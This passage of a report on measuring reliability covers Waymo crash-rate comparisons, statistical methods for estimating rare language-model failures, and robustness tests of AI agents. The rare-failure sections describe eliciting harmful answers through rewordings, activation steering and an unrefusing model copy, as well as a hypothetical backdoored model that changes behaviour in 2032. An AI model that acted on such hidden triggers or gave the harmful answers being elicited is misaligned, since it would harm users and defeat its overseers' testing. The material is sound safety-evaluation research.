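The human data in Teoh and colleagues' study allow a rough check. On non-freeway roads in four of Waymo's areas, 4,895 drivers were involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo had three confirmed crashes with a serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, though an unconfirmed case could add to that number.

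The conclusion depends on which of these numbers is right. If Waymo's true rate were the same as the human rate, the chance of at most one fatal crash would be about 2%, so zero or one would be good evidence that Waymo's rate is lower. The chance of at most two would be about 6%, which falls just short of the usual 95% standard. The benchmark is uncertain too. If the human rate on the streets Waymo uses were half as high, only three fatal crashes would be expected, and even zero would barely meet the standard.

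Waymo has almost reached the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but that figure applies only if there have been no deaths. It is also based on the number of people killed per mile on all American roads, including freeways. That rate is about half the rate at which drivers are involved in fatal crashes on these city streets. Waymo has now driven enough miles to provide some evidence about deaths, but the published totals aren't enough to determine whether its fatal crash rate is lower.

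### Objections to the comparison

Waymo chose its own benchmark and supplied most of the data. Quartz (2026) reports that critics want more independent evaluations. Waymo points out that its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals, that its crash counts use reports it must file with the federal government, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. These practices make arithmetic mistakes and hidden crashes less likely, but they don't show that Waymo chose the right benchmark.

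One complaint is that the average driver is too easy a benchmark, because human crash rates include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human safety bar "way too low" in a headline. Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect of its cars on the roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It does cite a study with the insurer Swiss Re that included a harder benchmark, human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than these newer cars and 92% fewer than human-driven cars overall. The harder benchmark accounts for vehicle age, but it still includes drunk drivers.

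The roads and conditions Waymo's cars drive in have changed as the service has grown. Waymo recalculates the benchmark for the districts its cars use, but it can't adjust for time of day, because official mileage data for human drivers is available only as a yearly average. The cities in the comparison get little snow, and the comparison excludes freeways. The results therefore apply to the places and road types where Waymo has driven, and a new city would need its own evidence.

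Empty cars are another source of bias. A human-driven car always carries at least one person who could get hurt, while a driverless taxi often travels empty between customers. Waymo replies that its injury counts include people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes with an airbag deployment are also down 82%, with no correction for unreported crashes. That is good evidence that empty cars don't explain most of the reduction.

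A harder objection to answer is that the record combines every software version since 2020, although a failure rate properly belongs to a single version. Waymo says that splitting the data would leave too few crashes to analyse, that safety researchers often group different versions of a technology, and that recent miles dominate the total. The last point is correct, since about 65% of the miles date from the 12 months to June 2026. Subtracting the previous data release from the latest one also gives a rough figure for the latest quarter alone. In that quarter, Waymo had about 28 injury crashes, compared with about 162 expected from the benchmark, a reduction of 80% to 86% after allowing for rounding.

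Even so, a bad version could go unnoticed in the total. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles and has about three injury crashes a week. If one version tripled the rate for a week, it would add only five or six crashes to the 183. Waymo says it approves each new version through a separate safety process and doesn't use this record to decide whether a version is safe enough.

Waymo's method has changed too. According to its release notes (Waymo, 2025), in October 2024 it began to count injuries of unknown severity and to weight the benchmark by district. In September 2025 it announced that it would drop its comparison of all crashes, including those with only property damage, because new federal rules no longer required reports of some minor crashes. Anyone comparing releases should check that the definitions match.

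### Independent comparisons

Waymo accounted for unreported crashes by raising the human crash count. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, reduced the driverless count instead. They read the operators' descriptions of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They kept 159 crashes, including those marked "maybe". Waymo cars without a human driver were involved in 64 of the 159.

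Over 50 million miles, Waymo's vehicles had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The researchers' judgements about which crashes were reportable were subjective, but they agreed fairly well with other information in the crash reports. The reports mentioned police involvement in 68% of the crashes judged reportable and in 16% of those rejected.

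The two human benchmarks differ widely in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, about a fifth of the 6.71 in Waymo's benchmark. Their benchmark includes Oakland and other surrounding cities, does not correct for unreported crashes, and gives no extra weight to dense districts. They still found that Waymo had 76% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, compared with 90% fewer on Waymo's safety page. The size of the reduction depends on the benchmark, but it is large with either one.

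For crashes of all severities, the reduction in San Francisco was only 35%. One possible reason, according to Waymo's release notes, is that California's police data omit many crashes without injuries, which makes human drivers look safer than they are.

According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), companies must report their crashes but not their miles, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. So Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. Cruise had 41 reportable crashes in driverless operation, but that number alone doesn't show whether its cars were safer than Waymo's.

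*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have, which doesn't require mileage data. A language model sorted the operators' crash descriptions into the types used in a national sample of police reports. Jang compared each type's share of all crashes under several definitions of a reportable crash. Two differences held under every definition. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' (0.23 to 0.46 times as large), and so did single-vehicle crashes (0.19 to 0.56 times).

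The result for single-vehicle crashes is more reliable than the result for turns across another vehicle's path, for which Jang had no comparable answer key. The model found all 59 of the single-vehicle crashes that Jang could check, but it also wrongly put other crashes in that category, so the real difference is probably larger.

Jang also studied who hits whom in rear-end crashes. How often cars are hit from behind depends partly on how much they are on the road, so the number of times a group of cars is hit can stand in for its exposure. Human-driven cars strike and are struck equally often, while driverless cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck. This measure would make driverless cars look safer than they are if they braked abruptly and so were hit more often per mile.

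The same study found that the federal data are easy to misread. Selecting driverless crashes by looking for reports that list no operator returns 455 Waymo crashes and only one other, because Cruise listed a remote operator. Towing is a poor sign of severity, since companies tow cars that can't restart their automated driving even when the damage is slight. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference in how often someone was hurt in driverless and human-driven crashes.

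Jang's method can't show whether driverless cars crash more or less often. A fleet with 100 crashes, 5 of them single-vehicle, has the same mix whether it drove 10 million miles or 100 million, but its crash rate is ten times higher at 10 million. To make crash rates available for every operator, Teoh and colleagues recommend that the federal government require mileage reports by month and location, with separate totals for driverless and supervised driving.

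## Estimating failures too rare to appear in testing

Suppose the refund agent has a 1 in 10 million chance, on each task, of paying out every open order by mistake. A test of 100,000 tasks has a 99% chance of missing this failure. But if many shops use the same agent for a billion tasks in total, they should expect it about 100 times. By the rule of three, a test of 100,000 tasks with no failures could still be followed by as many as 30,000 mass payouts in a billion tasks. To estimate the true rate to within 20% by ordinary testing, someone would have to check about 960 million tasks.

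Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, gave this problem its formal statement at the Alignment Research Center, a group that works on AI safety. They start from a distribution D of inputs, a model M, and a test C that returns 1 if an output is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The task is to estimate the following probability when it is too small for random sampling to measure:

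Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D

### Rare outputs and rare queries

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so each query has its own probability of leading to a failure. The failure rate is the average of these probabilities over all queries users send. A rate of 1 in 10 million could mean that every query carries that risk, or that one query in 10 million contains a phrase that always makes the agent pay every order, while all other queries are safe.

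Repeating one message often enough will eventually reveal a rare failure if every message carries some risk of it. But if only one phrase triggers the failure, the tester has to find that phrase, and an attacker who finds it can cause the failure at will.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found both kinds of risk in models that anyone can download. They sent each model 313 harmful requests, such as for help writing a deceptive email. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave a single reply built from its most likely words. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful answer.

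The estimated risk also depended on how a request was worded. A second model wrote 25 non-adversarial rewordings of each of 309 requests. For one request, about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance that another model, Phi-4, would answer harmfully was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most dangerous rewording.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates a rare failure by studying a modified system that fails often, then correcting for the modification. For a fixed customer message, it works as follows:

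1. Build a modified version of the agent that is much more likely to fail.
2. Draw N outputs from it and check each one for failure.
3. Give each failing output y a weight, p(y)/q(y), where p(y) is the probability that the original agent produces y and q(y) is the probability that the modified one does.
4. Add up the weights and divide by N.

Suppose the agent can cause a mass payout in two ways. It may misread "refund it all" as an instruction to refund every open order, or it may get stuck in a loop that repeats the payment command for one order after another.

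| Way of failing | Probability, original agent | Probability, modified agent | Weight | Expected number in 1,000 outputs | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading | 8 in 100 million | 8% | 1 in a million | 80 | 8 in 100 million |
| Loop | 2 in 100 million | 2% | 1 in a million | 20 | 2 in 100 million |

The contributions add up to 10 in 100 million, or 1 in 10 million, which is correct. With 1,000 outputs, the standard error is about 9.5% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about 1.1 billion outputs to be as precise.

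The example works well because the modification makes both kinds of failure a million times more likely. Suppose a different modified agent loops 20% of the time but misreads the message only once in a million outputs. A sample of 1,000 outputs would typically contain about 200 loops and no misreadings, giving an estimate of 2 in 100 million, which is five times too low. About one sample in 1,000 would include a misreading, and its weight of 0.08 would raise the estimate to about 800 times the true rate. Almost every individual estimate would therefore be wrong, even though the average over many samples would be correct.

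Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, express this with a formula for the estimate's variance, here divided by the square of the true probability:

relative variance = (1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

Here r is how often the modified system fails, and χ² measures how far its mix of failures differs from the original's. χ² is 0 in the first example and about 128,000 in the second, so the true standard error in the second is about 25 times the quantity being estimated. The shop couldn't see this from a typical sample, because all the loops have the same small weight and the estimate looks precise. Yang and colleagues warn that the weights in a sample can't be used to verify that it covers failure paths nobody has observed.

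Long outputs make the problem worse, because the weight of a text is the product of the ratios for all its tokens (words or pieces of words). If the modified model is 5% more likely than the original to choose each token in a 200-token text, its weight is about 1/17,000.

Angell and colleagues made their modified models by steering, which changes a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). They calculated the average difference between the activations on harmful and harmless examples, then added a multiple of that difference to the activations while the model wrote. To keep the modified model close to the original, they could blend the two models' word probabilities or switch back to the original after the first few words. They used 10% of the requests to choose the settings.

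These estimates used 10 to 20 times fewer samples and generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary replies. For probabilities around 1 in 10,000, 500 samples were enough. The evidence is weak for rarer failures, because even at 1 in 10,000 the ordinary replies would contain only one failure on average, and the comparison left out requests whose ordinary replies contained no failures.

Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events, but on small models and mostly simpler outcomes, such as whether a chosen token appears in the output. They trained the modified model to make the event more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. For token events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. But on the smaller model, GPT-2 Small, 5% of estimates for events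 in this range were wrong by more than a factor of about 16. With that margin of error, an estimate of 1 in 10 million could mean a true probability anywhere from 1 in 160 million to 1 in 630,000.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) also describes a way to sample unusual outputs without building a modified model. The method cuts a reply at some point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favours extreme outputs. It repeats this with the rule at several strengths, then weights and combines the samples. The paper uses the method to estimate how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. When Yang and colleagues tried it on events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, it found none.

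### When nobody can find a failing input

Wu and Hilton studied rare queries, so they had each model always output its most likely next token. They fed three small models random strings of tokens and asked how often a particular token would come out. To establish the true rates, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs for each model and input type, then kept target tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

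Importance sampling, which here meant favouring inputs that raised the target token's score, gave the best results, but it has to find at least one input that causes the failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is infeasible, but the probability of each code is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

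For such cases they proposed activation extrapolation. One version records the model's internal activations on n inputs, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and recombines the parts into n² artificial records. It then counts how many of these would produce the target token. With 65,536 inputs this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, but the count is accurate only if the two parts are independent. This version did better than ordinary sampling and worse than importance sampling. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes the broader aim of estimating rare failures without running the model on concrete inputs.

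### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Splitting replaces one very small probability with a product of larger ones:

P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 given level 1) × … × P(failure given the last level)

Suppose the shop runs the agent on 1,000 simulated tasks and ranks the runs by how much money the agent has paid out so far. It keeps the top 100, copies each one ten times from its saved state, and lets the copies continue with fresh randomness. It then repeats the process with the copies. If it takes seven such rounds to reach a mass payout, the estimated probability is 0.1⁷, or 1 in 10 million, and the shop has used about 7,000 runs. The standard error would be at least 25% of the estimate, and probably more because copies share part of their history.

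Splitting needs a score that rises as a failure approaches. Yang and colleagues point out that some failures, such as an agent deleting important data, have no natural score of this kind. If the agent goes from a normal refund to a mass payout in one step, the amount paid beforehand doesn't help predict the failure, and splitting has little advantage over ordinary sampling.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply splitting to queries instead of outputs. They convert random numbers into strings of tokens, send these to a model, and keep those that produce the longest replies. They then make small changes to the kept strings to create the next set of queries. The method requires no access to the model's internals, so they could test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well as ten open-weight models. They induced extremely long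 replies and estimated the probability of such replies with as few as 200 queries.

### Weighted ensemble sampling

A related method, which comes from physical simulation, gives each partial output a weight. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapted it to text:

1. Start N replies, each with weight 1/N, and let the original model write the first few words of each.
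2. Sort the partial replies into groups according to how likely they seem to end in failure.
3. Copy or drop replies at random until each group has about the same number, and divide each group's total weight equally among its members.
4. Let the model continue, and regroup at later checkpoints.
5. Add up the weights of the finished replies that failed.

Suppose 98 of 100 partial replies look harmless and 2 look suspicious. After regrouping, there are 50 of each. Each harmless reply has a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196, and each suspicious one has a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004. If 5 suspicious replies end in failure and no others do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002, or 0.2%.

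The original model writes every word, and regrouping preserves each group's total weight, so even badly chosen groups leave the estimate correct on average, though they make it noisier.

Liu and colleagues tested how often a small story model continues an innocent opening with toxic text. A reference sample of about a million stories contained 13 toxic ones, which put the probability at 12.4 per million. Each estimate then used 14,336 stories, a sample in which ordinary sampling would find no toxic story about 84% of the time. One version of their new method grouped stories first by the model's internal activations and later by how toxic the text already was. It gave an estimate of zero about 3% of the time, compared with 11% for the importance sampling of Angell and colleagues.

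The method's estimates averaged 12.9 per million, but their standard deviation was 20 per million, so a single estimate was still unreliable. Overall, the method was 2.2 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. A version that grouped stories only by toxicity was less efficient than ordinary sampling, probably because the first few words of a story rarely show how it will continue. Small differences between the methods' average errors mean little because the reference value is based on 13 events and has a standard error of about 28%.

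The tests on a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, covered more common failures. With 1,024 replies per estimate, the new method's average estimate for requests about illegal goods was 26% off a reference rate of 0.25%, while importance sampling's was 129% off. For two categories with rates of 2.6% and 3.8%, the new method's estimates varied at least as much as those from ordinary sampling would have.

Weighted ensembles have a clearer advantage when someone later broadens the definition of a failure. In one story test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the reference rate from 44 to 289 per million. Weighted ensembles estimated the new rate from the old samples with errors of 1% to 14%. The importance sampling estimate was 58% too low because its modified model had concentrated on the original kind of failure. The refund shop would be in the same situation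 if it later decided that paying half of the open orders by mistake also counted as a mass payout.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Extreme-value extrapolation doesn't look for the rare failure at all. It measures how failure probabilities differ between queries and predicts how bad the worst query will be in a much larger set. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this in four steps:

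1. Estimate the failure probability p of each query in a test set.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. For the ten highest scores, fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries with a score at least that high.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n to predict the highest score among n queries, and convert that score back to a probability.

Suppose the shop tests 1,000 messages. The riskiest has a failure probability of 0.1%, and the tenth riskiest 0.01%. A line through these two points implies that −ln p falls by a quarter each time the number of messages grows tenfold, from 6.9 at 1,000 messages to 5.2 at 10,000 and 3.9 at 100,000. The predicted failure probability of the worst message among 100,000 is therefore e^(−3.9), or about 2%.

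The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that under fairly general conditions the highest values in a large sample follow one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family.

The researchers' main test covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each, a model wrote 100,000 queries meant to elicit instructions. To save computation, they mostly calculated the probability of a specific harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, instead of generating replies and grading them. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

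The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed badly. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test with real replies, drawing at least 100 for each of 10,000 queries. Their predictions of when the highest failure probability would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time.

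Another kind of extrapolation keeps the query fixed and varies the model. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, blended Qwen 3 4B with a copy that no longer refuses harmful requests. They measured how often the blends complied, fitted a line to the logarithm of that rate, and extended it to the original model. The method matched ordinary sampling at identifying which requests the original would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts, while using up to 30 times fewer replies. It also beat importance sampling, but their importance sampling drew directly from the unrefusing copy, without the blending and tuning that Angell and colleagues used to reduce variance.

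### Scoring an estimate of a tiny probability

To compare these methods, researchers need a measure of error that works for tiny probabilities, and squared error does not. If the true probability is 1 in 10 million, an estimate of 1 in 100,000 is a hundred times too high, but its squared error is only about 10⁻¹⁰.

Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q:

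loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The formula penalises an estimate that is ten times too low almost five times as heavily as one that is ten times too high. That suits a safety test, in which an underestimate may lead someone to release a dangerous system. But when the estimate is zero, the formula divides by zero.

Estimates of zero are common, because a method gives zero whenever it finds no failure. In 99% of tests with 100,000 tasks, the shop would see no mass payout and estimate zero. In almost all the others, it would see one and estimate 1 in 100,000, which is 100 times too high. These estimates average out to the true rate, but discarding the zeros would leave only the overestimates.

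Wu and Hilton dealt with zeros by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know those probabilities in real use. Their alternative leaves the estimates unchanged and measures the error as an area between the truth p and the estimate q:

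loss = p^(α − 2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = q

The small number ε keeps the loss finite at zero. The exponent α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5 the two penalties are about equal. At α = 2 with ε = 0, the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss. The table gives the penalties for a true probability of 1 in 10 million, with ε set to a thousandth of that.

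| Estimate | Itakura–Saito loss | New loss, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times too high | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Ten times too low | 6.7 | 2.9 |
| Zero | Infinite | 59 |

The penalty for zero depends on ε, so anyone who compares methods should fix ε in advance.

The choice of α can reverse a ranking. Parulekar and Liu compared Wu and Hilton's recombination method with their own splitting method, which searches through internal activations. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, splitting did better on two of the three models and about equally well on the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, recombination did better because its errors tended to be overestimates. A team mainly worried about missing a dangerous failure might reasonably prefer recombination.

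The reference values are uncertain too. At a true probability of 1 in a billion, even 4.3 billion samples contain only about four failures, which gives a relative standard error of roughly 48%.

### Where the assumptions can fail

All of these estimates depend on which queries the system receives. Eshra and colleagues found that their probabilities varied substantially with how they generated queries, and say that their results don't estimate how common a behaviour is in deployment. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later ones come from the same distribution, and acknowledge that attackers may adapt. Replayed production traffic is more realistic than artificial queries, but it can't include requests that nobody has sent yet.

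A small change in the mix of messages can greatly change the failure rate. Suppose one message in 2 million contains a phrase that causes a mass payout 20% of the time. The overall rate is 1 in 10 million. If someone posts the phrase online and its share rises to one message in 2,000, the rate becomes 1 in 10,000. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a more extreme case, a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testing it only on present-day messages would give a risk estimate near zero.

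Extrapolation also assumes that the tail keeps its shape. The shop's forecast of 2% for the worst of 100,000 messages would be far too low if one of them contained a phrase, unlike any in the test set, that always caused a failure. Pernice and Aranguri suggest that the pattern Jones and colleagues found may come more from the set of prompts than from the model. The shop can check the line by forecasting the result for 10,000 messages from 1,000 and then testing 10,000. A match would be much weaker support for a forecast about a billion messages, which would extend the line by six orders of magnitude, when Jones and colleagues tested extensions of at most three.

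Angell and colleagues measured a random 30% of their reworded requests and checked a similar forecast on the other 70%. It worked well, but each request had 25 rewordings, so nearly every held-out query had another rewording of the same request in the measured set. A new kind of request would be a harder test.

Finally, these methods check hundreds or thousands of outputs, so a program has to detect the failures. The methods therefore estimate how often the program flags an output, and false flags can far outnumber real failures, as they did with the refund agent's grader. With importance sampling, employees can at least read the hundred or so flagged outputs and discard the false flags.

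This makes some failures much easier to estimate than others. A few lines of code can check whether the agent has paid every open order. But no such check exists for a reply that subtly misleads a customer about the refund policy, so an estimate of 1 in 10 million would depend on a grader whose error rate is probably far higher.

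## Measuring robustness to changed inputs, faults and attacks

Even a precise failure rate applies only to the conditions in which someone measured it. The refund agent's 0.1% covers requests in English while the order database and payment system work. A robustness test changes such conditions on purpose and measures how far performance falls:

1. Choose the changes, preferably ones that appear in the log or that someone has planned, such as a new date format.
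2. Check that the correct answer stays the same after each change.
3. Run the same tasks with and without the change.
4. Report the loss and its uncertainty separately for each kind of change.

In accelerated testing, engineers put a product under extra stress so that its faults appear sooner. Pan and colleagues class tests that put AI systems under stresses such as reworded queries and injected errors as accelerated testing.

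Testers often neglect the second step. A rewording that changes the task makes an agent look less robust than it is, and one that solves part of the task has the opposite effect. Rabanser and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write rewordings for their tests, and their published examples contain both faults. One customer has "3 checked bags", but in a rewording these become three bags "with me", which could mean hand luggage. In another task, the agent must find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, but one rewording names Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out the city.

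Changing the format of an input can also change the correct answer. If the database rewrites 3 April as 04/03, a British reader will take it for 4 March, and the order may seem to have missed the refund deadline. If 5% of the changed tasks have a new correct answer that isn't in the answer key, even an agent that handles every change perfectly will appear to lose 5% of its accuracy.

Running the same tasks twice makes the comparison more precise. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 past requests in their original wording and again in a new one:

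| | Correct when reworded | Wrong when reworded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct originally | 790 | 110 | 900 |
| Wrong originally | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 810 | 190 | 1,000 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 81%. The standard error of this loss is √(130 − 90²/1,000)/1,000, or 1.1 percentage points, and depends mainly on the 130 tasks whose outcome changed. The loss is therefore 9 points, plus or minus 2.2. If the shop had used different requests for the two wordings, it would have needed about 2,000 requests for each wording to get the same precision.

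Some of the 130 outcomes might have changed anyway, because the agent's outputs vary between runs. The shop can measure this variation by rerunning the tasks with the original wording. If the rerun changes 40 outcomes, 20 in each direction, the average loss is still about 9 points, but the shop can't attribute all 130 changes to the wording.

### Five kinds of change

| Change | Example for the refund agent | What the shop has to establish |
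|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Please refund order 4417" becomes "can i get my money back for 4417" | The new message asks for the same thing |
| Data format | The database renames a field or writes dates differently | The record still holds the same facts |
| Tool fault | The payment system doesn't respond | What the agent should do instead, such as try again or pass the case to an employee |
| Unfamiliar input | A customer used a payment method the shop has just introduced | The correct answer, from an expert |
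| Attack | Someone tries to make the agent pay a refund that isn't due | How many attempts the attacker had, and with what resources |

Tests of tool faults need a careful definition of success. If the payment system issues a refund but its confirmation gets lost, an agent that tries again may issue the refund twice. The test must therefore check what happened to the money as well as whether the agent finished the task.

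The fault test by Rabanser and colleagues triggers a fault in 20% of tool calls, but agents see far fewer errors than that. Timeouts make up 30% of the faults and server errors 25%, and the rest include rate limits, network failures and damaged replies. According to the published pseudocode, the test software retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. The agent sees an error only if all three retries fail, which happens in 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 2.1%, of calls. Over a task with ten calls, the agent has a 19% chance of seeing at least one error. In the pseudocode, a call that fails all three retries never reaches the tool, so the test can't detect double payments.

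To test unfamiliar inputs, which have no original version to compare with, the shop can collect requests of a kind absent from its earlier tests, have experts decide the right answers, and compare the agent's failure rate on these requests with its rate on familiar ones. It should count correct answers, wrong answers and handovers separately. An agent that hands over 30% of such requests and gets 1% wrong may be safer than one that attempts them all and gets 8% wrong. Drift can gradually make rare kinds of request common, so this test also gives early warning of how drift might affect the agent.

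### What the robustness ratio hides

Rabanser and colleagues score robustness as a ratio:

robustness = accuracy under the change / normal accuracy, capped at 1

The ratio is easy to compare across agents, but it says little about how many more failures users will see.

| Normal accuracy | Accuracy under the change | Ratio | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 0.90 | From 80% to 82% |
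| 90% | 81% | 0.90 | From 10% to 19% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 0.99 | From 0.1% to 1% |

The first two agents get the same score, although errors barely rise for one and nearly double for the other. The third scores much better, although its errors rise tenfold. The ratio is therefore least informative for agents that are good enough to work unsupervised.

The ratio can also exaggerate the difference between two agents. On τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page gives a normal accuracy of 67.7% and a ratio of 0.89 for rewordings. The *Claude 3.5 Haiku* page gives 42.3% and 0.74 for an older, weaker model. These figures imply that the two error rates rose by similar proportions, even though GPT-5.2's ratio makes it look far more robust. GPT-5.2's error rate rose from 32% to about 39%, an increase of 22%, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's rose from 58% to about 69%, an increase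 of 19%.

Capping the ratio at 1 is a smaller problem. The cap removes chance results above 1 but keeps those below it, so an agent unaffected by a change will score slightly below 1 on average. Small differences in the ratio mean little because they can come from very few runs. With 26 tasks run five times each, an agent with 70% accuracy has 91 successes, so two extra failures lower its ratio from 1.00 to 0.98.

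A report that gives both accuracies, the difference between them and the ratio of the error rates avoids most of these problems.

### Consistency over repeated runs

A system can also fail when nothing has changed. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline's agent that approves a refund on three of five attempts and denies it on the other two, though the request and the policy are the same. Two customers with identical requests could then get different answers, which might expose the airline to legal claims.

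Agent A from the first section always solves the same 90% of tasks, while Agent B has a 90% chance on every task.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Tasks solved at least once in five runs | 90% | Over 99.9% |
| Tasks solved in all five runs | 90% | 59% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |

B's 59% is 0.9⁵, the probability that it succeeds in all five runs. B would rank above A if one success in five runs were enough, but far below A if all five runs had to succeed. Pan and colleagues recommend the stricter measure for reliability claims.

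The outcome-consistency score comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), where p is the share of runs that succeed. The variance is highest, 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing by this maximum and subtracting from 1 gives:

1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = (2p − 1)²

Averaging this quantity over all tasks gives the two scores in the table.

With only a few runs per task, the score is too high on average, because an inconsistent agent sometimes gets the same result every time by luck. The expected excess for a task is 4p(1 − p)/K, where K is the number of runs. With five runs, B would average 0.71 instead of 0.64, and an agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0. Scores from tests with different numbers of runs are therefore not directly comparable.

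Real agents usually fall between A and B. Bjarnason and colleagues ran a coding agent repeatedly on the same tasks, and it solved 34.4% of them on an average attempt. With an equal chance of solving every task, it would have solved 88% of them at least once in five attempts and 0.5% all five times. The actual figures were 52.9% and 15.5%, so the agent was fairly reliable on some tasks, consistently failed others and was inconsistent on the rest.

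### Fifteen agents on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested six OpenAI models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.5 and two settings of GPT-5.2), four from Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash) and five from Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7). The agents did 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, which checks whether a database ends in the correct state, and 165 research tasks from GAIA, which requires an exact answer.

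Each agent ran every task five times under normal conditions, with the temperature set to zero if the model supported that setting. The researchers then tested the agents on five rewordings of each task, written to imitate real users' typos and abbreviations. They also tested them with the injected faults and with altered formats, such as "2:00 PM" for "14:00:00". After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o read the records and judged whether the agent had broken any rules and how serious its errors were.

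Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, lists scores averaged over the two benchmarks. The scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | Lowest agent | Highest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome in each run | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| | Same kinds of action | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| | Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| | Similar cost and time | 0.68 | 0.81 |
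| Robustness | Tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| | Changed formats | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| | Rewordings | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration: stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| | Discrimination: successes get higher confidence than failures | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| | Brier score, which combines the two | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Safety | Tasks without a rule violation | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| | Mildness of the violations | 0.39 | 0.88 |

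Agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a task in more ways.

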